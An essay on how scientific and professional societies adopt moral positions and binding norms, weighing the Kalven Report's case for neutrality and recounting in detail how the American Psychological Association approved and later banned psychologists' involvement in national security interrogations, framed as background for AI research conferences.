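# Scientific societies between open membership and moral positions: earlier cases and the question of binding norms in AI

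## What a scientific society is, and the ways it can take a moral position

A scientific society is a voluntary organisation of researchers in the same field that holds meetings, publishes journals and gives prizes. Most practise big-tent membership, admitting everyone qualified in the field, whatever their employer or views. For example, a psychologist who works for the army and one who is a pacifist can both be members on the same terms.

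That arrangement is strained when some members want the society to take a moral position. A moral position here is an official act, from a press statement to a rule, by which a body says that something is right or wrong. Psychologists have had to decide whether colleagues may assist at military interrogations, and physicians have had to decide the same about executions. Researchers in artificial intelligence, who meet and publish mostly at conferences, now face similar questions. How much a decision matters depends a good deal on what the body that made it can take away from a person who ignores it.

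### What each kind of body can take away

A learned society exists mainly to exchange research, and it can do little more to discipline a member than exclude them from that exchange. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work on health data, has fairly typical powers. Its *Disciplinary Action Policy* allows it to bar a member from leadership posts or from attending events in person, and to suspend or end their membership, but expulsion does not take away the member's job.

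A professional association also represents an occupation's interests and usually has a code of ethics. The line between scientific societies and professional associations is blurred, and many bodies are both. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest voluntary association of US physicians, disciplines members through a procedure much like a court's. Under the AMA's *CEJA rules in cases of original jurisdiction*, an investigating jury draws up charges, the physician has thirty days to answer them, and a hearing follows. The ethics council can then admonish, censure, put on probation, suspend or expel the physician. An expelled physician loses AMA membership but can go on treating patients. Most members who come before the council do so because a state has already acted against their licence. The AMA's code affects more physicians than its council does, because state regulators draw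 on the code in judging all physicians, members or not.

Certifying boards are private too, but the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) tells physicians that many organisations make certification a condition of employment. More than a million US physicians hold a certificate from one of its 24 boards, according to its *Discover Your Future as a Board Certified Physician*. ABMS (2025) also suggests asking whether a certification programme revokes certificates when physicians breach its standards of conduct. A specialist who loses the certificate may therefore lose their job, even though no law forbids practising without it.

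The licensing board is a public authority with the legal power to decide who may practise at all. A US physician can get a licence without a specialty certificate, but cannot practise without a licence. *About Physician Discipline*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), lists the measures a board can take, from a reprimand or fine through probation and suspension to revocation, after which the physician can no longer practise in that state. A physician cannot easily avoid discipline by moving, because within 24 hours the federation alerts other states where the physician holds a licence.

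Conference foundations do not fit neatly on this scale. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, belongs to a non-profit foundation whose power over researchers comes from its ability to refuse papers for the conference programme. Organisers can desk-reject a paper for breaking rules, without judging its scientific merit. A well-known professor can disregard such a rejection, but a doctoral student about to look for a job may find it worse than expulsion from a learned society.

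### The forms a moral position can take

In rising order of force, a body can choose among these:

1. Silence, whether the body has a policy of neutrality or has simply never discussed the matter.
2. A technical study, in which a panel describes what a practice does and leaves the verdict to others.
3. A public statement addressed to governments or the public, which asks nothing of members.
4. An advisory guideline, which tells members what they ought to do and attaches no penalty.
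5. A code backed by expulsion.
6. Loss of a certificate.
7. Loss of a licence.

A binding norm is a rule on conduct backed by a penalty that the body can and does impose. On this list, binding norms begin at the fifth form, and only if somebody enforces the code. A code under which no member has ever faced a charge is in effect an advisory guideline. A conference rule that organisers enforce by desk rejection also counts as binding, although the conference has no members to expel. Most societies cannot use the last two forms on their own. A society that wants people to lose their licences over a practice has to persuade a public authority to adopt its rule.

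The forms also suit different questions. "Is the death penalty wrong?" is a public question, and physicians have no better claim to answer it than anyone else. "May a physician carry it out?" is a question about the profession's own conduct. A person's answer to one does not determine their answer to the other. A supporter of capital punishment may want doctors kept out of executions because patients need to trust doctors, while an opponent may think a doctor's presence spares the prisoner pain. Penalties fit only the conduct question, since a society can expel a member for an act and stay open to people who disagree about the death penalty, which it could hardly do if it expelled people for their opinion.

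The distinction does not always hold. If state law requires a physician at every execution, a professional ban on taking part obstructs executions whatever the drafters intended, and supporters of the death penalty will reasonably see it as a move against them.

### The Kalven Report

The classic argument for restraint concerns universities. In February 1967 the president of the University of Chicago asked a faculty committee under Harry Kalven, a scholar of free speech law, to describe the university's role in political and social action. In *The Value of Institutional Neutrality for Free Inquiry*, the Yale law professor Keith Whittington traces the request to student protests over the university's bank, which had joined in lending to the government of South Africa.

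The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967) starts from the university's purpose, which is to discover and spread knowledge. That work needs people who are free to dissent, so criticism of society has to come from individual professors and students, with the university as "the home and sponsor of critics". If the university adopts a view by majority vote, it censures the minority who disagree, and the committee behind the report saw no mechanism that would avoid this. The report concludes that there is "a heavy presumption" against collective positions on the issues of the day, however appealing the cause.

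The committee allowed exceptions. The university has a duty to resist when society threatens its mission or its freedom of inquiry. It also unavoidably acts as an institution when it is an owner, an investor or a giver of honours, so in rare cases it must consider whether its dealings offend "paramount social values". The economist George Stigler, a member of the committee, did not accept this last exception. He wanted the university to conduct its business with honour and never to use it to promote moral or political values.

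The University of Chicago committee wrote in the Kalven Report that a university is not a club, a trade association or a lobby. A professional association is a little of all three, so by the committee's reasoning the presumption against speaking is weaker there. A learned society is closer to a university. The report's authority is also recent. *The Kalven Report, Institutional Neutrality, and Academic Freedom* (Post, 2023) notes that it was controversial when it appeared and that no major institution endorsed it until the University of North Carolina did so in 2022. Among scholarly associations, taking positions is normal practice. Jay Greene and Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, deplore this practice. They examined 99 associations and found that 81 percent had taken an official position on at least one of five subjects, including immigration,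 climate change and the war in Ukraine.

### Arguments for restraint, and the replies

Members pay for a journal and an annual meeting. They did not join to have a majority issue statements in their name. Whittington, writing about university departments, thinks that publishing a dissent alongside the statement does not solve this problem, because the collective statement overshadows the dissent. Dissenters are not rare. The president of the American Council of Learned Societies wrote in a message to members that views on the Middle East differ within every one of its member societies (ACLS, 2025).

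In April 2024 the executive committee of the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) declined a petition, signed by 450 political scientists, for a statement condemning Israel's killing of civilians in Palestine. Hana Kubátová (2024), who had sat on the committee, defended the decision in *Scholarly societies and political crises*. Adam Standring, one of the petition's two drafters, replied in *‘The case for neutrality as academic freedom’*. He argued that a university employs its academics, whereas membership of a scholarly association is a looser, voluntary tie, and nobody expects to agree with every position of a club, party or trade union they belong to. This is a good answer as long as members can easily leave. But where careers in a field depend on one society's journal and meeting, a member who dislikes its statements is not much freer than an employee.

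Whether statements actually silence anyone is a separate question. The American Association of University Professors' *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025) rejects the claim that they necessarily do, noting that the Kalven committee itself took a collective position and Stigler still dissented in public. It concedes that pressure to conform is greater in a small group and suggests anonymous voting as a protection. Post treats the effect on freedom as an empirical question to be settled case by case. Standring asks for evidence of the harm, which Kubátová's essay does not provide.

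The next argument for restraint concerns expertise. Whittington argues that a vote counts each member equally, so a majority who have never studied a subject can overrule the few who have. By this reasoning, a letter signed by thousands of academics should carry no more weight than one signed by thousands of plumbers. Whittington does not object to technical studies, such as the American Political Science Association's old report on party reform, because panel members and later scholars remained free to reject the conclusions. This seems to me a fair criticism of me-too petitions on public questions, but it is much less persuasive about a profession's own conduct. Physicians know what a doctor does at an execution, and they train that doctor and vouch for them. They have no special knowledge of right and wrong, but neither does the legislature or employer that would otherwise set the rule.

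Then there is the damage to the society. Dissenters may leave, and a body that speaks once will have to explain each later silence. Kubátová presents neutrality as a protection against charges of double standards. Her own association shows how hard it is to adopt neutrality late: Standring asks why the ECPR had condemned the actions of Russia, Iran, Turkey and Hungary and would not condemn Israel's. (It had also declined, the previous October, to condemn the Hamas attack.)

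Standring's broader reply is that silence also favours a side, because neutrality in the face of injustice leaves the existing state of affairs in place. Janet Halley, a Harvard law professor, argued more sharply in The Harvard Crimson in February 2024 that an institution can profess neutrality while acting in ways that take a stand, and that its claim then only hides what it is doing. The strength of this argument depends on what the society ordinarily does. A society that accredits training in a disputed practice, or sells exhibition space to the firms that carry it out, already supports the practice and cannot claim to be neutral. The same society has no comparable part in a distant war, and its silence there changes very little.

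### Leaving, or protesting from within

The usual terms for what unhappy members do come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, who called leaving "exit" and complaining or protesting from within "voice". Exit is quicker and takes less work than voice, but a member who quietly stops paying dues doesn't explain why, as a protesting member would. When opponents of a statement resign, they also make the next one easier to pass, because they can no longer vote against it.

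People normally make little use of voice, meaning protest and other efforts to change a policy. Looking back on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) explained that everybody enjoys a better policy whether or not they worked for it, so people who want one wait for someone else to make the effort. People who seem apathetic are often waiting in this way. But the protests after the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 persuaded Hirschman that people sometimes come to want protest on public matters for its own sake, as the nearest thing to having the policy, and participation then rises sharply.

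Suppose a society has 10,000 members, of whom 700 earn their living from a disputed practice. Of the other 9,300 members, 6,510 mildly oppose the practice, 930 mildly favour it and 1,860 have no view. Someone then proposes a rule against taking part in the practice.

The society first refers the proposal to a committee of twelve, which will need a hundred unpaid hours from each committee member. Of the 700 members who earn their living from the practice, one in ten volunteers, or 70 people. Of the other members, one in 300 volunteers, or 31 people. If the organisers draw the twelve at random from these 101 volunteers, about eight seats go to people who live from the practice, although they are 7 percent of the membership and their proportionate share would be less than one seat. The committee recommends against the rule. This can happen without anyone cheating, and organisers may even prefer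 practitioners because they know the subject.

Now suppose that opponents collect enough signatures to force a ballot. Voting takes five minutes.

| Group | Members | Turnout | For the rule | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live from the practice | 700 | 90% | 0 | 630 |
| Mildly oppose the practice | 6,510 | 20% | 1,302 | 0 |
| Mildly favour it | 930 | 20% | 0 | 186 |
| No view | 1,860 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

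The rule passes by 1,302 votes to 816, or 61 percent. But if turnout among those with mild views falls below about 11 percent, the 700 and their sympathisers win the ballot as well. If the bylaws demand a two-thirds majority, that turnout has to reach about 27 percent for the rule to pass. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who may call a ballot and what majority it needs.

Societies differ in who decides whether to take a position. At the Association for Asian Studies, a majority of the twelve voting board members decides whether to issue a statement. At the American Sociological Association, Inside Higher Ed reported in spring 2024, the council voted down a resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza and the question then went to the members, as had happened over the Iraq War. No one has suggested that any council member's income depended on either war, so livelihood is only one reason why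 a committee and a membership may disagree. Officers also have to worry about holding the organisation together.

In the invented society, the 700 can still resign. If they all do, the society loses 7 percent of its dues and its new rule no longer covers anybody who does the work, because it cannot expel people who have already left. A physician, by contrast, cannot give up the licence issued by a licensing board and go on practising.

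## How the American Psychological Association came to approve interrogation work

The American Psychological Association (APA), the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States, is both a learned society and a professional association. The heaviest penalty under its code of ethics is expulsion. In 2015 it had 122,500 members, and about 7 percent of them, some 8,600 people, worked with or for the US Defense Department, according to Psychiatric News, the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association. In June 2005 an APA task force declared that psychologists could ethically help to interrogate prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and similar places. The APA's board made this official policy within a week.

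Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from a review that APA commissioned from the law firm Sidley Austin in November 2014, after a book by the New York Times reporter James Risen accused the association of shaping its ethics rules to suit the government. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) draws on more than 50,000 documents, the most important of which are old APA emails, and on interviews with 148 people. The lawyers could not compel testimony and had no security clearance, and a few important witnesses refused to meet them. Their findings are therefore much stronger on what APA officials wrote to one another than on what happened in interrogation rooms.

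### What psychology owed the Defense Department

Psychology became a large profession in the United States partly because the armed forces needed it. The army gave intelligence tests to more than 1.7 million recruits around the First World War. Academic and applied psychologists later split into two associations, but their work during the Second World War brought them back into one, and APA grew from about 4,000 members to 14,000 over the following decade. The military and the Veterans Administration then wanted more clinicians than the universities could train, and APA built much of its system for accrediting courses in response. By about 2010, the army employed some 600 clinical psychologists, the navy 130, and the Veterans Administration nearly 3,400.

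The department had also helped psychologists in their long rivalry with psychiatrists, who are physicians and can prescribe drugs. Between 1991 and 1997 it ran a project that trained about ten psychologists to prescribe. Though the project was small, it gave APA an answer to psychiatrists who insisted that only a medical school could teach prescribing.

APA had once defied the Defense Department by refusing military advertisements because the armed forces excluded gay and lesbian people. The ban lasted from 1991 to 2004, the year before the task force met. By then the department was deciding how far psychologists and psychiatrists would advise on interrogations, and APA officials hoped psychologists would get the leading role. The benefits went to the profession, and Hoffman and colleagues compared the department to a "rich, powerful uncle". They did not find that APA was seeking any particular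 grant or that it received much money from the department itself.

### Standard 1.02

The task force inherited a code of ethics with a large loophole. Standard 1.02 covers conflicts between the code and the law. The 1992 version required psychologists in such a conflict to make known their commitment to the code and try to resolve the matter responsibly, but it did not cover what to do if that failed.

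In October 2000 the committee revising the code proposed two changes. It widened "law" to "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority", which APA understood to include military orders. It also added that psychologists who could not resolve a conflict between the code and such authority "may adhere" to its requirements. The revised code took effect in June 2003. A psychologist who objected to an order but failed to change it could now carry it out without violating the code. Critics called this a Nuremberg defence, after the plea of Nazi defendants that they had only followed orders.

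Many critics also believed that APA had made the change to protect interrogators, but the wording was in the draft almost a year before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which is strong evidence against this. Hoffman and colleagues found more ordinary motives. Therapists in child custody cases received subpoenas for patients' records and faced jail for contempt if they kept the records confidential. Army psychologists who refused an order to disclose a soldier's treatment risked a court martial. Many psychologists in private practice also felt that plaintiffs' lawyers and state licensing boards were using the code against them.

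The drafters had warnings. One commenter wrote that the new sentence read too much like the excuse of following orders. APA's committee on international relations, thinking of psychologists under totalitarian governments, asked for a clause tying the standard to basic human rights. Celia Fisher, who chaired the revision, put that phrase in a non-binding part of the code because the drafters doubted that they could define human rights precisely enough to discipline anyone for violating them. They were unsure, for example, whether counselling a woman who wanted an abortion might count as a violation. In February 2002, a member of APA's council asked whether the code covered helping police interrogators to "break down" a suspect. Fisher replied that such specific guidance was beyond the code's scope, and mentioned Standard 1.02 as relevant.

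The revision may have changed less in practice than its critics suppose. Under the published guide to the 1992 code, military psychologists were already not in violation if they tried and failed to resolve a conflict with their organisation. The new sentence put such a permission in the code itself rather than in a commentary.

### Choosing the task force

On November 30, 2004, the New York Times reported on a leaked document in which the Red Cross alleged that psychologists at Guantanamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". APA officials expected members concerned with human rights to bring a strong resolution to the Council of Representatives, the elected body that normally makes policy. Partly to head this off, the president-elect, Gerald Koocher, suggested a task force, which became the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security (PENS). The American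 Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) opens with the board's charge, which was to examine whether the ethics code gave adequate guidance for national security work and whether APA needed a policy on it, and did not include investigating what psychologists had done at Guantanamo.

| Group | Size | With military or government ties |
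|---|---|---|
| APA members (2015) | 122,500 | about 7% (Defense Department only) |
| Staff's suggested members, January 2005 | 10 | 4 |
| Nominees, March 2005 | 111 | about 30% |
| Voting members appointed | 9 | 6 |

As in the invented society, people with a stake in the practice were over-represented among the nominees. But about 70 percent of the nominees had no military or government ties, and the selectors could easily have appointed a different task force. The four selectors were Koocher, APA president Ronald Levant, one other board member and APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke. They had a thick binder on the nominees and one outside letter, from Debra Dunivin, the army's lead psychologist for interrogation support at Guantanamo, recommending names. Her list included five of the six Defense Department members first chosen. Dunivin was married to Russ Newman, the head of APA's directorate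 for practising psychologists, who helped plan the task force and spoke forcefully at its meeting. The officials who knew of this conflict of interest did not disclose it.

Aalbers and Teo (2017) argue in *The American Psychological Association and the torture complex* that elected leaders accepted such a task force as fair because they misapplied a belief in diversity. APA's military division had only 400 to 600 members, so insiders saw it as a minority that deserved a seat on any panel dealing with its work, and forgot that it represented the profession's most powerful patron. Aalbers campaigned against the policy for years and is not a neutral witness, but the explanation fits people who raised no objection even though they had no wish to please the Pentagon.

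### Three days in June

The task force met in APA's boardroom from June 24 to 26, 2005. Its most influential member was Morgan Banks, the command psychologist of the Army Special Operations Command. He brought a draft army policy that he and Dunivin had written, and its central formula was that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical and effective". Truthout's *Safe, Legal, Ethical, and Effective*, which calls for annulling the task force's report, notes that the same phrase was already in the operating procedures for psychologists at Guantanamo, and that members learned this on the first day.

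Three voting members, Michael Wessells, Jean Maria Arrigo and Nina Thomas, had no military ties. Wessells, who worked on the protection of children in war zones, proposed that psychologists hold themselves to the Geneva Conventions even though the government had declared that the conventions did not cover the detainees. Arrigo and Thomas agreed, but the proposal failed. The Defense Department members answered that they could not publicly take a position beyond what US law required, which is understandable for government employees. But Koocher, who sat in as a representative of the board, called international law a "distraction", although APA was not a government department and nothing obliged him to say this.

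On the second day Wessells asked for limits on particular techniques, such as sleep deprivation and forcing prisoners to hold painful positions. Behnke, who was drafting the report during the meeting, had included a paragraph against consulting on techniques that cause psychological distress, with a wide exception for purposes such as preventing violence. Banks objected even to this and wrote a replacement by hand. It required psychologists only to bear in mind that the person under interrogation might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

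Behnke promised the three dissatisfied members that a casebook with specific examples would follow within months, and they let the report go through on that understanding. By January 2006 there was still no casebook, and Wessells had resigned. In 2011 Behnke drafted thirty pages of examples and told colleagues he planned to post them on APA's website "quietly, very quietly".

### What the guidelines allowed

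*Psychologists Outline Interrogation Ethics* quotes the report's main conclusion, that the ethics code allowed psychologists "to serve in consultative roles to interrogation". The report also set out twelve guidelines. Psychologists were to take no part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. They could not be a detainee's therapist and also advise on that detainee's interrogation. They could read a detainee's medical records but not use them in ways that harmed the detainee's safety and well-being. Other guidelines dealt with confidentiality, competence and seeking advice in difficult cases. The task force also rejected a CIA psychologist's argument, made to APA the year before, that the ethics code did not apply to national security work.

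These were real rules, and the one against mixing the roles of therapist and adviser was clear enough to follow. The ban on torture was not, as an example shows. Suppose that a psychologist at Guantanamo suggests keeping a detainee awake for several nights:

- The guidelines did not define torture, but Justice Department memos of 2002 did, and by June 2005 the public knew about them. Physical pain counted only if it matched that of a serious injury "such as organ failure", and psychological harm only if it lasted "for months or even years". Several sleepless nights would usually fall short.
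- The task force had refused to adopt international definitions of "cruel, inhuman or degrading", and the government already described its treatment of detainees as humane.
- The ethics code told psychologists to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people they work with. Some of the military psychologists held that pain or distress is not necessarily harm.
- If a superior gave the order and the psychologist thought it unethical, Standard 1.02 allowed them to obey after raising an objection.

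So a psychologist could make the suggestion and reasonably claim to have kept every rule. The memos also gave interrogators a reason to want a psychologist present, because having consulted an expert could show that they did not intend to cause severe mental pain. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that APA officials had this in mind, but they concluded that Behnke kept the language vague on purpose. When he quoted the code's principles in the report's introduction, he left out the opening sentence, with its instruction to "take care to do no harm".

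### An emergency

The task force finished its report on a Sunday. By the following Friday, July 1, the board had declared an emergency and adopted the report as APA policy without a meeting or a telephone call. In an email to the board, Levant described the emergency: "APA and psychology are getting pretty well trashed in the media". The New Yorker was about to publish a long article on interrogation methods. A colleague had also told Behnke that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's executive assistant was waiting by the fax machine for a copy of the report.

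APA could have waited six weeks for the council to meet. Long-serving officials could remember the board declaring an emergency only for matters such as refinancing a loan before interest rates rose. The board's decision may also have been invalid, because the law on non-profit corporations in Washington required a unanimous written vote for a decision without a meeting, and the reviewers could find emails from only eleven of the twelve directors.

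The APA afterwards made the process look more regular than it had been. *APA Interrogation Policies* lists several inaccurate announcements, including a press release stating that the council had endorsed the report. Levant told New York Times readers that the guidelines were strict, although Wessells, Arrigo and Thomas had accepted the document because they understood it to be a first step.

### The physicians refuse, and the work moves

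In October 2005 Levant toured Guantanamo with Steven Sharfstein, the president of the American Psychiatric Association. Both then spoke with military officials. Psychiatric News reported that Levant thought psychologists could take part in interrogations as long as there was no torture, while Sharfstein thought it ethically problematic for physicians to take part at all.

In May 2006, the psychiatrists adopted a position statement that no psychiatrist should participate directly in interrogating a person in custody. Direct participation included being in the room, suggesting questions and advising on techniques for a particular detainee. The AMA followed in June with a rule that physicians must not conduct or directly participate in an interrogation. The rule expressly barred them from monitoring one with the intention of stepping in. Both bodies still allowed their members to give interrogators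 general training.

These rules were easier to apply than APA's because they depended on what the physician was doing, not on how badly the detainee suffered. Psychiatrists only had to know whether they were in the room or giving advice, without having to judge where distress becomes torture. However, the psychiatrists' statement carried no penalty of its own, so it was only an advisory guideline.

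APA's support influenced Defense Department policy. In June 2006 the department issued an instruction that physicians would not ordinarily serve as "behavioral science consultants", the specialists who advised interrogators. Psychologists would do the work, and psychiatrists could be assigned only with high-level approval and when there was a shortage of qualified psychologists. William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary responsible, told reporters that APA's "clear support" had influenced the department's thinking, since the psychiatrists had offered nothing similar. In October the army's medical command adopted Banks's draft almost word for word as policy, and the 2013 version of that policy still contained the whole PENS report.

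APA's leaders thus got what they had wanted for the profession. The psychiatrists' refusal helped to keep psychiatrists out of interrogations, but there is no reason to think that it reduced the number of interrogations with an adviser, since another profession was willing to supply one. Meanwhile, Behnke's media strategy was to maintain that APA's position hardly differed from that of the two medical bodies.

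### How staff weakened the members' resolutions

Many members were angry about the policy, and the council was the obvious place to overturn it. In the years after PENS, Behnke and Banks worked together to prevent that. Behnke regularly sent Banks drafts of APA's public statements for approval before anyone else saw them, and reminded him in one email that "discretion about prior review is essential".

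Behnke rarely opposed a resolution openly. He offered to help its sponsors with the wording, which most of them took as support. He then replaced passages that would have troubled the Defense Department with milder ones, often after checking the new text with Banks, and urged the sponsors to involve the military psychologists for the sake of consensus. When that was not enough, he drafted letters opposing the resolution for prominent military psychologists to sign. He even involved himself in decisions about who was invited to lunch with APA's president and where they would sit. The council did pass resolutions in 2006 and 2007, and the second added some substantial restrictions. But they were policy statements, not part of the enforceable code, so no psychologist could lose their membership for ignoring them.

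Standard 1.02 took even longer to change. In August 2005 the council asked the ethics committee to consider adding a human rights limit to it. Behnke wrote the committee's refusal and spent the next four years delaying the matter. The change came only after the council set a deadline, and the American Psychological Association's *2010 Amendments to the 2002 Ethical Principles of Psychologists* (2010) records its adoption in February of that year. Nobody could now use the standard "to justify or defend violating human rights". The new wording was stricter than the 1992 standard, which had contained no such limit, although CounterPunch's *The Battle Over Informed Consent* (2010) described the change as essentially a return to the wording before 2002.

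From 2006 Behnke also taught ethics to psychologists who supported interrogations, at an army base in Arizona. The fees, $1,250 to $5,000 a class, seem to have gone mostly to APA. He told his supervisor about the classes, but the board did not know that its ethics director was a Defense Department contractor. His annual reports for 2006 and 2007 listed only workshops in Sierra Vista, Arizona.

APA's structure helps explain how one employee could have so much influence over an elected body. Aalbers and Teo observe that APA's president changes every year while senior staff remain, and that the staff often write the letters presidents sign and choose the members of the task forces presidents appoint. Most members hardly notice, since many academics join for the conference and cheaper journals, and many clinicians for insurance. This is the apathy that Hirschman described, and it left decisions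 to paid staff who had a reason to care about them. Opponents of the policy could bypass the staff through a direct vote of the membership, but they did not win one until 2008.

### The complaint against John Leso

APA publicly encouraged members to file an ethics complaint if they thought a colleague had taken part in abuse. Behnke promised that APA would "adjudicate any allegation" of unethical conduct by a member.

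John Leso was an army psychologist on the team that advised interrogators at Guantanamo. In 2005, Levant asked about opening a case against him based on press reports, and Behnke falsely replied that Leso was not a member. Complaints filed in 2007 and 2008 alleged that Leso had set up interrogation procedures and presided over sessions in which interrogators used abusive techniques. The ethics office opened a "preliminary investigation" and wrote to Leso and one of the complainants. It suspended the matter while a state licensing board considered its own case, and resumed when the board took no action. It then searched the internet and waited for more information to become public. The office never questioned witnesses, although Banks, Dunivin and others who might have known something were in regular touch with APA. After six years it closed the case without opening a full investigation.

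Neither APA nor the licensing board made any finding against Leso, and what he did remains in dispute. The official who recommended closing the case wrote that depriving detainees of sleep, withholding food and isolating them might not amount to cruel or degrading treatment, depending on the circumstances. APA was publicly calling its rules strict while its ethics office treated their vagueness as a reason not to apply them.

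Even a vigorous investigation could have led to little punishment. A complaint in 2005 named James Mitchell, the psychologist who helped to design the CIA's interrogation programme and later described on television how he had waterboarded prisoners. APA staff found three members with that name. He was one of them, but staff did not check. He resigned from APA nine months later, while the complaint was still pending, which put him beyond the only penalty APA could impose.

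### The defence

The psychologists whom the review criticised most have rejected it, and several later sued. Their main defence of the work itself is that psychologists made interrogations safer. People with complete power over others tend to use more and more of it unless someone stops them, a tendency military psychologists call behavioural drift. At the schools where US soldiers learn to resist interrogation by playing prisoners, a psychologist watches the instructors for this drift. Banks and Behnke argued that a psychologist at Guantanamo protected detainees in the same way.

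This argument has some merit, since a detainee facing a harsh interrogation is probably better off with a trained observer who has the authority to stop it. But a soldier in training has consented, and no one expects an attack if the soldier stays silent. At Guantanamo, the psychologist was also supposed to make the interrogation "effective", working alongside an interrogator they might have to report. Michael Gelles, one of the six Defense Department members of the task force, was among those who doubted that psychologists were especially suited to the role. If safety had been the purpose, the task force could have limited psychologists to observing. It did not, because neither the department nor APA wanted to give up the advisory work.

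APA's officials also insisted that the guidelines were their own independent judgement. The emails make this very hard to believe. Behnke wrote nearly all the messages that the task force's non-voting chair sent to its members before the meeting, and the formula at the centre of the report came from Banks. Hoffman and colleagues called the relationship collusion, and found little evidence that anyone at APA had seriously discussed what the right ethical position would be. Their account of motive is more open to challenge. The psychologist Richard Kilburg complained that they had assigned motives to people, and their claim that APA wanted to "curry favor" is an inference, though it fits what APA stood to gain. They found that APA's officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and took care not to ask about it, but did not find that the officials knew of an abusive interrogation programme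 or set out to support torture.

A more serious objection came in October 2015 from Banks, Dunivin, Newman and Larry James, another army psychologist on the task force. In a reply posted on the Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report*, they wrote that the review omitted "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines already in force when the task force met. If so, guidelines that matched the department's were not necessarily loose. APA rehired Hoffman in 2016 to look at those policies. Banks's interview with the reviewers counts against this objection. Ten years after the meeting, he still would not rule out every stress position and thought that holding a detainee in a push-up might be acceptable. Even if the department's rules in 2005 were as strict as the four psychologists maintain, APA had no rule of its own that would have stayed strict if the department relaxed them.

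## How the American Psychological Association reversed itself

Jean Maria Arrigo, one of the three task force members without military ties, did not block the 2005 report but then became one of its best-known opponents. In 2007 she told APA's convention how much people with military ties had dominated the task force's meeting. Stephen Soldz and Steven Reisner, psychoanalysts in Boston and New York, led a campaign from outside APA's governing bodies. Reisner ran for APA president on the issue in 2008 and lost.

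Other opponents left APA, a response Hirschman called exit. Kenneth Pope, a former chair of its ethics committee, resigned in February 2008. A larger group stayed members but withheld their dues in protest. Those who had resigned could not vote in the ballot that the remaining dissidents were trying to force.

### The 2008 ballot

APA's rules let members bypass the council by petition. The dissidents' petition proposed barring psychologists from working in places that hold people "outside of, or in violation of" international law or the US Constitution, unless the psychologists worked directly for the detainees or for an independent third party protecting human rights. In September 2008 the members passed it with 59 percent of the vote, 8,792 to 6,157.

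The proposal addressed where psychologists worked, regardless of what they did there. Soldz later explained in CounterPunch that even a therapist at Guantanamo was part of the system that held and abused the prisoners. Early reports described interrogators planning sessions around phobias recorded in medical files and mental health staff persuading prisoners to give up hunger strikes.

In October Physicians for Human Rights (2008) declared that the Pentagon and the CIA must now stop using psychologists in interrogations, but they did not. The ballot had not settled who would decide whether a prison broke international law, and the US government maintained that its own prisons did not. APA also announced that it could not enforce the new policy under its ethics code, because only the ethics committee could make new ethics rules. The council rescinded the 2005 task force report in 2013 but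 still did not declare Guantanamo off limits. Just Security's *The APA’s Watershed Move to Ban Psychologists’ Complicity in Torture*, by a supporter of the dissidents, says it took seven years, an investigation costing more than $4 million and a huge scandal before APA did what its members had voted for.

### The investigation and the departures

When Risen's book appeared in October 2014, APA's leaders denied wrongdoing, but the following month the board commissioned the review by David Hoffman and his team. The board had little choice but to hire outside investigators, because the accusations concerned APA's ethics office and senior staff, and few critics would have believed an inquiry run by the same people. According to SIOP's *Notes From the APA Council of Representatives Meeting*, APA cooperated fully with the lawyers and gave them thousands of emails and documents.

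The report became public in July 2015 through a leak to the New York Times. APA fired Behnke, its ethics director. The chief executive and his deputy announced their retirement, and the head of communications resigned. Soldz writes that in late 2004 eight senior officials had discussed by email how to handle the question of whether psychologists could help to "break down" a prisoner by means short of torture. Within months of the report's publication, seven of the eight had left APA.

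The council met in Toronto in August. Elizabeth Carll, reporting for one of APA's divisions, noted that members had to read the 590-page report on top of an agenda of more than a thousand pages. APA's president, Barry Anton, and other officials named in the report recused themselves. Hoffman answered questions in a closed session. The council then voted to ban members from taking part in national security interrogations. The World Socialist Web Site (2015) gave the result as 156 to 1, with seven abstentions and one recusal. The American Psychological Association (2015), in its letter to members, gave it as 157 to 1, with six abstentions and one recusal. KPBS's *Psychology Group Votes To Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (2015) reported that the only vote against came from Larry James, a retired army colonel who had worked at Guantanamo and sat on the 2005 task force.

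The council had tolerated much weaker policies for ten years, and its members are unlikely to have all changed their minds about interrogation in a month. But they had just learned how staff had handled their earlier resolutions, and the people who used to soften the wording had left or recused themselves. A vote against the ban would also have looked like support for the officials in the report. The margin therefore overstated how firmly the council held the new position, as a much closer vote three years later showed.

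### What the ban forbids

Under the American Psychological Association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions*, psychologists may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" interrogations in national security cases. They also may not advise on conditions of confinement that might make such an interrogation easier. The ban covers detainees held by the military, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, and extends to private contractors and joint operations with allied governments.

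The ban closed the gap in the 2005 guidelines. A psychologist who suggested keeping a detainee awake for several nights could once argue that the treatment fell short of torture. Under the ban, any suggestion is a violation. The council also replaced the US government's narrow definition of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment with the one in the UN Convention against Torture.

The ban still allows psychologists to advise on humane ways of gathering information as general policy, as long as the advice does not relate to a particular interrogation or to detention conditions. They may also help with police interrogations inside the United States where suspects have their full constitutional rights. The AMA and the American Psychiatric Association had made no such exception for the police. According to *Just Security*, APA's exception was political, because forensic psychologists would have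 opposed a wider ban and the ban's sponsors feared losing the vote.

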